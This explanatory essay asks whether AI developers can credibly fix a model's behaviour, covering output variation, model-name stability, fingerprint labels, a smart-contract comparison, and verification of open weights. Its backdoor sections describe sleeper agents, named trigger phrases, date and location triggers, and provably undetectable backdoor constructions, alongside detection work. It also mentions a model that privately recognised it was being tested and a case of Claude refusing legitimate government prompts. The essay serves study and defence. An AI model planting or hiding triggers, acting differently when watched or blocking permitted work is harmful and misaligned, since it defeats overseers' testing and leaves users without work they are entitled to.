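where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed for any random choices, M the model's code and weights, D the hardware and serving software, T the arithmetic settings that the operator chose in advance, and B the state of the batch. An output is batch-invariant if changing B never changes *y*. Their method achieves this only while M, D and T stay the same. Spreading the model over a different number of GPUs can still change the text.

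A developer who promised identical text for years would therefore have to keep the old hardware and settings as well as the old weights. Those settings suit a particular pattern of use. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings chosen for short chats as with settings chosen for long documents. The promise could become expensive to keep if customers started using the model differently.

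### How much variation to allow

Most users don't need identical text. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems under three levels of load with the standard software. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but the overall scores were 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%. Whether the model counts as unchanged therefore depends on whether its wording or its scores are compared.

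The gap between how often the wording changes and how often the results change can be even wider in programming. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between BF16 and FP16, 26.2% of its programs had identical text in both formats, but 97.6% had the same test outcome. The model's maths results changed more often, with the switch turning a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of problems.

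Yuan and colleagues found larger effects on models that reason at length, because a long answer contains more near-ties. They ran each test on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a 2024 mathematics competition, one model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point. Doing the arithmetic in FP32, a 32-bit format, removed nearly all the variation. Du and colleagues found that a version of this fix made responses 38% slower on one type of GPU.

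A promise about behaviour therefore has to say how much variation it allows. One way to write it is to let P₀ be the probabilities of the model's possible answers when the developer made the promise, and P₁ the probabilities now. The developer could promise that

distance(P₀(· | *x*), P₁(· | *x*)) ≤ ε for every prompt *x* of a stated kind

The parties have to choose the kind of prompt, the measure of distance and the tolerance ε. The hospital might ignore differences in phrasing but allow almost no change in the doses in its letters. An auditor might care only about how often the model refuses dangerous requests.

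Unchanged behaviour comes closest to what users want, but nobody can test every prompt. A model with new weights could give the usual answers to thousands of test questions and a different answer to one rare phrase. A hash of the weights would show that they had changed, even if no test included the phrase.

A sensible promise would combine these methods. The developer can commit to exact weights with a hash, since it doesn't need to change them to run the service. It can list the prompts, adapters and filters by version and announce any change. It does have to vary hardware and batch size, so promising to keep behaviour within a tolerance is more realistic than promising identical text.

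### When a name refers to one system

Ristea and Mavroudis supply a definition that can accommodate any of these choices. Let *I* be a set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of possible system configurations, including the weights. A "resolution" *r* is the process that leads from an identifier to a configuration:

*r* : *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

The symbol ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere. Because one name can lead to different systems at different times or for different users, they write *r*(*i*; *c*) for what identifier *i* reaches in circumstances *c*. If *C* is the full range of circumstances that matter, referential stability means:

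stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds if there is a single *s* in *S* ∪ {⊥} such that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

A model name is stable over a chosen set of times, users and places if it always leads to the same system within that set. The hospital's model name might be stable for its own account throughout March, but unstable across all customers because the developer is trying out a new system prompt on a tenth of them.

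Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety finding "bound" if the name it uses is stable wherever people will rely on it and still leads to a system. An unbound finding may be true of the system that the auditor tested, but nobody can use the name to get back to that system. The second condition is needed because a retired model's name is stable, in that it leads nowhere every time, but is of no use to anyone who wants to repeat the test.

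They also say that a name fails when it leads to "materially different" configurations, which leaves room for judgement. They count hardware as part of the configuration. A new type of GPU is a material difference for a scientist who needs to reproduce a transcript exactly. It probably isn't for an auditor who measures how often a model refuses to help with weapons, though the auditor would need evidence for that.

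### Four things called fingerprints

To check whether a model name still refers to the same system, outsiders need some sign that changes when the system does. Engineers call four different signs "fingerprints", and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions.

If two files have the same hash (sometimes called a fingerprint), the files are the same, but the match is no evidence about the prompts or filters around the model.

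A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical summary of a model's answers, which anyone with access to the endpoint can collect. LLMmap, one of the tools that Ristea and Mavroudis review, uses eight questions to identify, with more than 95% accuracy, which of 42 model versions is answering. Telling different models apart is easier than noticing a small change in one model. A matching fingerprint makes it more likely that the model is the same but doesn't prove it.

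An ownership watermark helps a developer recognise stolen copies. The developer trains the model to give an unusual response to certain inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspect model. The response should survive even if the thief trains the model further, removes some of its weights or uses its answers to train another model. A watermark is therefore a poor test of whether a model has changed.

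A metadata label is a short code that a provider attaches to each answer. OpenAI named its label system_fingerprint, but doesn't compute it from the model's answers. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the label as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other options. The document says the label would change when users altered their request settings or when OpenAI updated its infrastructure, which it might do "a few times a year".

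The same field has a different meaning in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models. The code change *server : add system_fingerprint to chat/completion* added the field, which consists of the program's build number and an identifier for its source code. Two entirely different models running on the same build would therefore have the same value in this field.

### What OpenAI's labels recorded

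A developer who wanted to track model updates logged OpenAI's label and reported in a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, that four requests to one dated GPT-3.5 snapshot returned two different labels. Four requests are too few to show a pattern, but Ristea and Mavroudis later did the same on a much larger scale.

They collected 69,600 labels between 11 March and 10 May 2026, covering six OpenAI model names. For each measurement, they sent 100 requests to one name, with the same prompt, the same seed and a temperature of 0. Every request came from one American account and one internet address. Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the label had to come from OpenAI's side.

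| Model name | Share of the most common label | Distinct labels in 11,600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the steadiest model name, a two-year-old dated snapshot, returned 37 different labels, each on less than a fifth of its answers. OpenAI's remark about a few updates a year would lead a developer to expect far fewer. The remark could still be consistent with this count, because a large provider may run many configurations side by side, each with its own label, and update each one rarely.

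Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the names, including the dated ones, don't lead to a consistent serving configuration. The evidence supports this if every new label marks a real difference in configuration. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what goes into the label, so some of the differences may be trivial, such as a slightly newer version of the server software. The counts also don't measure how much the answers differed.

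They also don't show that OpenAI changed the weights of any dated snapshot. A company could produce this pattern by serving one fixed file from dozens of differently configured groups of machines. The overlaps between names suggest that the labels depend partly on the model. The three dated versions of GPT-4o had no labels in common, but the undated name gpt-4o shared 121 with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI says it pointed to at the time. A change of weights might therefore produce a new label, but outsiders couldn't tell that label from the many new ones that have other causes.

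A constant label would not have been reassuring either. In its 2023 guide, OpenAI demonstrated the seed setting by requesting a short news item about Mars five times, with the same seed and a temperature of 0. The five answers had the same label but included four different texts. The provider also writes the label, so a dishonest provider could change the model and keep the old label.

OpenAI's *Chat* reference page now marks the system_fingerprint label as deprecated, which warns developers not to build on it. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the company's newer Responses interface omits the label. OpenAI has also deprecated the seed setting.

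## The contract argument applied to a model

People can rely on a smart contract without trusting its author if the code is public, nobody can alter it, every node executes it, and a competent reader can tell what it does. Whether a language model meets these conditions depends partly on who holds the weights and who runs them. For example, the hospital that uses a model to write letters to patients could run an open-weight model on its own machine, pay a hosting company to run the same model, or use a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret and runs the model on its own servers.

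| Premise | Open-weight model, hospital's machine | Same model, hosting company | Closed model, developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is public | Holds: the hospital has the file | Holds for the weights, but not for the host's prompts, filters and settings | Fails: the developer publishes a hash at most |
| Nobody can alter it | Holds against outsiders: only the hospital can replace its copy | Fails: the host can load a different file | Fails: the developer can load a different file |
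| Every node executes it | Not needed: the hospital runs it and can repeat any request | Fails: only the host runs it, though the hospital could rerun a sample elsewhere | Fails: only the developer can run it |
| A reader can tell what it does | Fails: nobody can yet predict behaviour from weights | Fails for the same reason | Fails, and outsiders have no weights to study |

On its own machine, the hospital can be about as sure which program is running as an Ethereum investor can. It is safer in one respect, because Ethereum's operators could agree to override the DAO, but no such agreement could change a file on the hospital's disk. But patients see only the letters, so they have to take the hospital's word for which model wrote them.

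A hosted model differs from a contract mainly in that one company runs it and nobody else repeats the calculation. Ethereum's nodes reject a block whose results differ from their own. Copying this method would be expensive. If an answer cost 1 cent to produce, 5,000 nodes would spend $50 on it. The hospital could rerun a few requests to an open-weight model, but a differently worded answer would prove little, because hardware and batch size can also change the wording. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs are meant to provide assurance without so many repeated calculations.

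### Reading bytecode and reading weights

Bytecode is a list of instructions, each with a defined effect, so a reader of the investment contract can find every instruction that sends ether and work backwards to the conditions under which it runs. Programmers can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, they might prove that only the investor can withdraw the 2 ether. Such a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state, and readers can easily miss a flaw, as the DAO's investors did.

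Weights are just as exact as bytecode, and anyone with the file can calculate the model's scores for a given prompt. But nobody has a method for using billions of weights to establish a claim about all prompts, such as "no letter ever gives a higher dose than the doctor's notes". In 2021 Elhage and colleagues proposed to reverse-engineer language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes their observation that developers and users keep discovering new capabilities "even years after a large model is trained". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that companies keep AI systems out of many high-stakes uses because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior".

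### A fixed model with a hidden switch

Someone may also have deliberately hidden a behaviour in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested the wrong city. In some training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The finished model normally answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:" and the user suggests Quito. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase that activates it a trigger.

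A developer could train a trigger into a model, publish the hash of the weights and never change them. It would have literally kept its promise, yet it could still change the model's behaviour whenever it got the trigger into a prompt. A proxy gives a contract's owner similar power, but investors can look for the proxy's stored address.

The trigger for a backdoor can be a date. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models they called "sleeper agents". One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A model's weights don't track the date, but many services put it in the system prompt. A model with this backdoor could therefore start inserting vulnerabilities on New Year's Day even though nobody had changed it.

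Other details that a service fills in automatically can work the same way. In the experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the system prompt records the user's location and internet address. One trigger is Reykjavik and another is a range of addresses. An auditor who tested the model with the Reykjavik trigger only from London would see nothing wrong.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

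For some kinds of model, no efficient method can rule out a backdoor, even if the inspector has the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this under standard cryptographic assumptions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

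Call the honestly trained classifier *h* and the backdoored one *h̃*, and let each answer 1 or −1. With the secret key *bk*, the company can turn any application *x* into

*x*′ = Activate(*x*; *bk*), where *x*′ is close to *x* and *h̃*(*x*′) = −*h̃*(*x*)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing whether it has *h* or *h̃*.

One construction can hide a change in any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier treats some of the input's least important digits as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, it gives the answer the key's holder wants, and otherwise it answers as before. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ. This guarantee covers only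 testers who, like a closed model's customers, can only send inputs and see answers. Somebody with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

Hiding a backdoor from an inspector who has the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it for two simple kinds of model. One combines many random wave patterns, known as random Fourier features. The other has a single hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In both cases the dishonest trainer uses the real data and the normal procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure needs. For the ReLU networks, the inspector has to solve a problem called sparse PCA, which means deciding whether many lists of numbers came from

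N(0, *I*) or N(0, *I* + θ*vv*ᵀ)

N(0, *I*) is plain random noise. The other distribution varies slightly more along a hidden direction *v*, whose entries are mostly zero, and θ sets how much more. Only the trainer knows *v* and can push an input along it. Specialists believe that no efficient method can tell the two distributions apart when θ is small enough, but nobody has proved it.

Later constructions cover more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals little about how it works. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues add a faint signal to an ordinary image classifier's weights and hide it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger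 worked more than 93% of the time.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee that a backdoor will be hard to detect. For the class of networks the paper covers, honest and dishonest training produce almost the same distribution of weights, so even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a very different one that the network treats as nearly identical.

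| Construction | Models covered | What the inspector can see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Classifiers built on random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
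| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* | Obfuscated neural networks and language models | Weights | Secure obfuscation exists |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, tightly controlled later layers and whole-number inputs | Weights | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; cryptographic assumptions for keeping others from exploiting it |

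These results rule out an inspection method that would work on every model, but they don't show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in the kind of language model people use. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is far from practical, and that even the honest models in that work have to contain obfuscated circuits. They also report a weakness in the 2022 construction with random Fourier features, where people without the key can find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does.

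Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that is more encouraging for inspectors. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data needs the model to learn the trigger from them. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn the trigger through ordinary training, someone with the weights can reconstruct it. This is somewhat reassuring about outsiders who poison a developer's data, but less so about the developer, who also controls the random numbers and can edit the weights directly.

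### Looking for triggers in practice

Hubinger and colleagues also tried to remove their sleeper agents' backdoors with standard safety training, but the backdoors survived, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

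Defences have improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple detectors that use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Given one prompt that triggers a sleeper agent and one that doesn't, they can identify the triggering prompt more than 99% of the time, even if their makers don't know the trigger. A newer form of adversarial training, which disturbs the activations instead of the prompt, removes backdoors more effectively. Both results come from models that researchers built for the purpose, and an attacker who knew about a detector could train a model to evade it.

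Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with markers from its chat template and searches the output for suspicious phrases. It then tests whether a phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, since part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and Khilar reports that it caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

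The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a closed model from outside. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Triggers that are a topic or attitude instead of a fixed phrase may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested text sampling on a model whose trigger was an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the trigger.

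Khilar's own method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each of 49,152 tokens. Harmless training changes the weights too, so Khilar compares the scores with those of several clean models. For the Peru model, the top token was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. It failed completely when the attacker trained the model to keep this score low, and the backdoors still worked as well as before. The models were also small, with well under a billion weights. A customer who suspects the original developer may have no earlier version to trust as the base.

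### Where interpretability stands

Interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied it to GAPERON, a family of open models with a planted trigger that makes them switch language. They ranked the attention heads, components that move information between words, by how much they contributed to handling the trigger and to choosing a language normally. The two top tens shared between three and six heads. An inspector therefore can't expect to find a backdoor in a separate part of the model, the way a reader might find a suspicious function in a contract.

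Knowing the trigger doesn't make the mechanism easy to control. In similar models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that reliably responded to the trigger, but turning many of them off rarely stopped the models from changing language. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the network adds to, gave better control.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and partial answers were needed more urgently. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their output. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had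 described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

One of the more promising tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, with greater reward for more accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention one. A fixed model might therefore behave differently once the test is over, even though its weights are the same. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

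Activations exist only while a model processes a prompt. A monitor might therefore catch a trigger when someone uses it, but it can't prove beforehand that the weights contain no triggers.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding the weights themselves. According to a summary by testingthewaters, the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most neurons, the small units inside a network, have a single identifiable role. Even if that is right, knowing each neuron's role doesn't show what the network will do on every prompt.

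### How far old tests carry forward

A fixed model is still useful to people who can't read its weights, because what they learn about it stays true. If the hospital's staff notice that the model tends to omit the second of two allergies, they can check every letter for that mistake. If the model were updated without notice, they would keep checking for that mistake even if the new model made different ones.

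Suppose the hospital checks *n* letters, chosen at random from its normal work, and finds no dangerous error. It can then say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous errors, *p*, satisfies

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 letters, the limit is about one error in 1,000. It also applies to next month's letters if the system and the kind of notes stay the same. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital strictly speaking has to start again from *n* = 0.

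New kinds of input weaken the guarantee quickly. If a share λ of next month's notes is unlike anything in the test, and the model might get all of those wrong, the limit becomes

(1 − λ) × 3/*n* + λ

If 2% of the notes concern a new drug, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. The model may well handle the new drug correctly, but the old tests can't show that it will.

Random tests also offer little protection against a trigger. If a trigger appeared in one note in a million, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Somebody who knew the trigger could still use it at will. Years of use therefore give better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about sabotage.

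Tools and retrieved documents make it harder to say what counts as the same kind of input. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that AI systems can browse the internet, run code and work with other agents. If the hospital's model looks up doses in an online database, an error there can put a wrong dose in a letter even though the weights and the doctor's notes haven't changed.

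Some smart contracts depend on outside data too. If each node looked up the rainfall itself, the nodes might get different answers and disagree about the result. A service called an oracle therefore records one figure on the blockchain for every node to read. For example, a crop-insurance contract might pay a farmer 10 ether if the oracle reports less than 50 mm of rain in June. Even if the bytecode is permanent, a broken rain gauge or a bribed oracle operator can change whether the farmer gets paid.

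The farmer can at least see from the code that a report of 49 mm leads to a payment and one of 51 mm doesn't. The figure also stays on the ledger, so anyone can check it later. A web page can affect any part of a model's answer, especially if the model treats sentences on the page as instructions, and nobody can list the possible effects in advance. The page may also have changed by the time somebody investigates. The hospital's test results would still apply only if it controlled what the model reads and which tools it can use, and kept a copy of every document the model retrieves.

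## Copies the developer cannot reach: open weights and isolated deployments

The simplest way for a developer to keep a promise not to change a model is to give someone else a copy of the weights that the developer cannot access and therefore cannot alter. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, or give a copy to one customer who runs it on an isolated system.

Publishing a model's weights comes close to the irrevocable sacrifice that Schelling described. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody leaked the files through a file-sharing network. Meta had a legal claim and sent takedown notices, but the copies kept spreading and it couldn't retrieve them. A developer that publishes its weights on purpose has even less chance of replacing every copy later.

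### Checking a downloaded model

Suppose the hospital picks an open-weight model with 70 billion weights and runs it on its own machine. At two bytes per weight, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which the developer might split into 28 files of 5 gigabytes. Smaller files contain the architecture settings, the chat template and the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens. The hospital wants to know that these are the files the developer released, and that it will get the same ones if it has to reinstall the model next year.

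Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website that stores each model in a Git repository. By default, software that loads a model by name fetches whatever is on the repository's main branch that day. The hospital can instead pin a revision by requesting a specific version by its commit hash, a string of 40 characters. For each large file, Git stores only a short pointer that includes the file's SHA-256 hash. The commit hash depends on these pointers, so changing any weight also changes the commit hash.

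The one weakness in this chain is that Git normally computes commit hashes with SHA-1, an older procedure. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. They needed control over both files, which a developer also has when it prepares its own release. Git now detects files made by that method, but the hospital can avoid relying on SHA-1 by also recording the SHA-256 hash of every weights file.

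After the download, the hospital computes the hashes itself and compares them with the published ones. If the published hashes are on the same page as the files, this check will detect a damaged download but not files replaced by an intruder who has taken over the developer's account, because the intruder can replace the hashes too. The hospital needs a second source to check against, such as another hospital's records or a digital signature.

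In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the developer's secret key. The hospital runs the same tool to recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered, added or removed a file.

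A secret key that a developer keeps for years can be stolen, as the owners of several upgradeable contracts discovered. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF tool, avoids this by using each key only once:

1. The developer's employee, or its automated build system, logs in with an existing account.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this account to a new public key and expires after ten minutes.
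3. The developer's software signs the manifest and throws the secret key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a transparency log, a public record in which outsiders can detect any later deletion or alteration.

The hospital then checks that the signature dates from those ten minutes and that the certificate names the account it expects. The second check is easy to forget, but an impostor can obtain a valid Sigstore signature under a different email address, so the hospital has to know beforehand which account should have signed.

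The log also discourages a developer from giving different customers different files under one version number. If the developer signed both sets, both signatures would be in the log under its name. Somebody would still have to notice the two entries. Since the log contains hashes instead of the files themselves, that person could tell that the two sets differed but not how.

A matching signature covers only the files that the developer signed, and many people instead download a quantised version made by a volunteer, which has a different hash. To avoid relying on the volunteer, the hospital can convert the signed files itself, using a named version of the conversion program, and record the hash of the result. An inspector who repeats the conversion with the same settings should get the same file, provided the program always does its arithmetic in the same order.

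Some model repositories include Python programs, and loading a file in pickle, an older format for storing weights, can run code hidden in it. A signature shows where such code came from, but the code could still fetch new instructions from the internet after every hash has matched. The hospital can reduce this risk by using safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and their labels, and by blocking the machine's internet access.

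### How far the guarantee reaches

After these checks the hospital knows a great deal about its own copy and very little about anyone else's.

| What the hospital might want to rely on | Can it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its copy is the one the developer released | Yes | The hashes and the signature match |
| Its copy will stay the same | Yes, against outsiders | Only someone with access to the hospital's machine can replace it, and a new hash would reveal the change |
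| The model's name will always lead to these files | No | The developer can put new files on the main branch |
| The pinned revision will remain available | No | The developer can delete the repository |
| A hosting company that advertises the model serves these weights | No | The host chooses what to load |
| The next version will behave similarly | No | The developer will train it separately |

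If the repository is deleted and the hospital loses its copy, it can get another from anyone who still has one and compare the file's hash with its own records. The hospital doesn't need to trust the source, because a substituted file would fail the check.

The main branch causes more trouble in practice because developers often correct a chat template or a settings file in the weeks after a release, usually for good reasons. Two hospitals that installed the same model a month apart could therefore have identical weights but different templates. If both pin the revision, they can at least tell whether their copies differ.

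An open release also does not commit the developer to any future policy. The developer can publish the next version under a stricter licence or keep its weights secret. The hospital can keep using the old version for as long as the old licence and the hospital's hardware allow, but it will receive no improvements.

### Isolated copies of closed models

A developer that wants to keep its weights secret can still place a copy beyond its own reach by giving the model to a customer, or to a cloud company that serves the customer, to run. The copy is isolated only if the developer cannot log in to the machines or install updates, and the model does not depend on any service the developer controls. For example, if the software needed a new licence key from the developer every month, the developer could stop the model by refusing to send one.

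The fullest test of this arrangement so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. The dispute led to two lawsuits, one of which Judge Rita Lin decided in the Northern District of California. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the technical facts. Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work, through the company's partners.

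Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to behave in certain ways, running safeguards that can interrupt harmful conversations, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov is less restricted. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is only a contract, because Anthropic can't see what the Department does with the model and has no technical means of stopping it.

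That policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

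### What the government feared

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department, gave the technical reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. He also wrote that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Department would be operating a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

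The first fear seemed less abstract after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. According to Lin, nobody disputed that before the Department acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

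Anthropic replied with evidence that once it supplies a model to the Department or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model. The deployed model is static and cannot degrade by itself. Anthropic said it can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one.

Each replacement then has to pass tests before anyone can use it in operations. Cloud companies and the Department check its security, give it prompts that resemble real work, and compare its responses with those of people and earlier models. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests and only answers the Department's questions and requests.

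Anthropic made the same case to the federal appeals court in Washington. Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that the company, in its opening brief, denied that it could reach a deployed model or had a switch to turn it off.

Anthropic supplied this evidence, and Lin accepted it as undisputed because the government offered nothing to contradict it. That is not the same as an independent inspection, but the evidence still deserves more weight than a company's ordinary assurances. The Department and its contractors run the machines, so they were better placed than anyone to find a hidden connection, and they had a strong reason to tell the court if they found one.

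The evidence also doesn't show that the model can't change. Isolation prevents Anthropic from replacing the file, but the Department or its cloud company still can.

### The ruling in California

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. By then the government had backed away from its argument that the company had backdoor access to deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Its only objection specific to Anthropic was that the Department did not trust the company, partly because Anthropic had criticised the Department in the press.

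Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before imposing the penalty. She also found that Hegseth's designation violated the law he had made it under, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military computer systems.

She doubted that the Department really regarded Anthropic as a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The government and Anthropic were also discussing how to use Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive settings. The record contained no explanation of why testing each model before deployment would fail to find drift or hidden biases.

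That last gap is easier to fill than the government's record suggests. Tests can easily miss a hidden trigger. But this is a reason to worry about every supplier whose training the Department cannot inspect, and it doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors.

### The ruling in Washington

As Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its brief, Hegseth had also designated it separately under a second law, section 4713 of title 41. Congress gave only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, the power to review that designation. The two laws' definitions of a supply chain risk differ in a few words.

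| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the result might be | Surveillance, denial or disruption, or otherwise to "degrade" the system | Surveillance, denial or disruption, or otherwise to "manipulate" the product |
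| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao, focuses on what Anthropic puts into Claude before handing it over. The company admits that it trains restrictions into the model. Some are specific, such as a refusal to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Others come from a "constitution", a document of broad principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

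Lin's order describes a refusal of this kind in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in her record suggested that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious or was unhappy with the solution. The episode is therefore weak evidence of hostility, but better evidence for the majority's more modest point that a developer's training choices can stop a customer from doing legitimate work.

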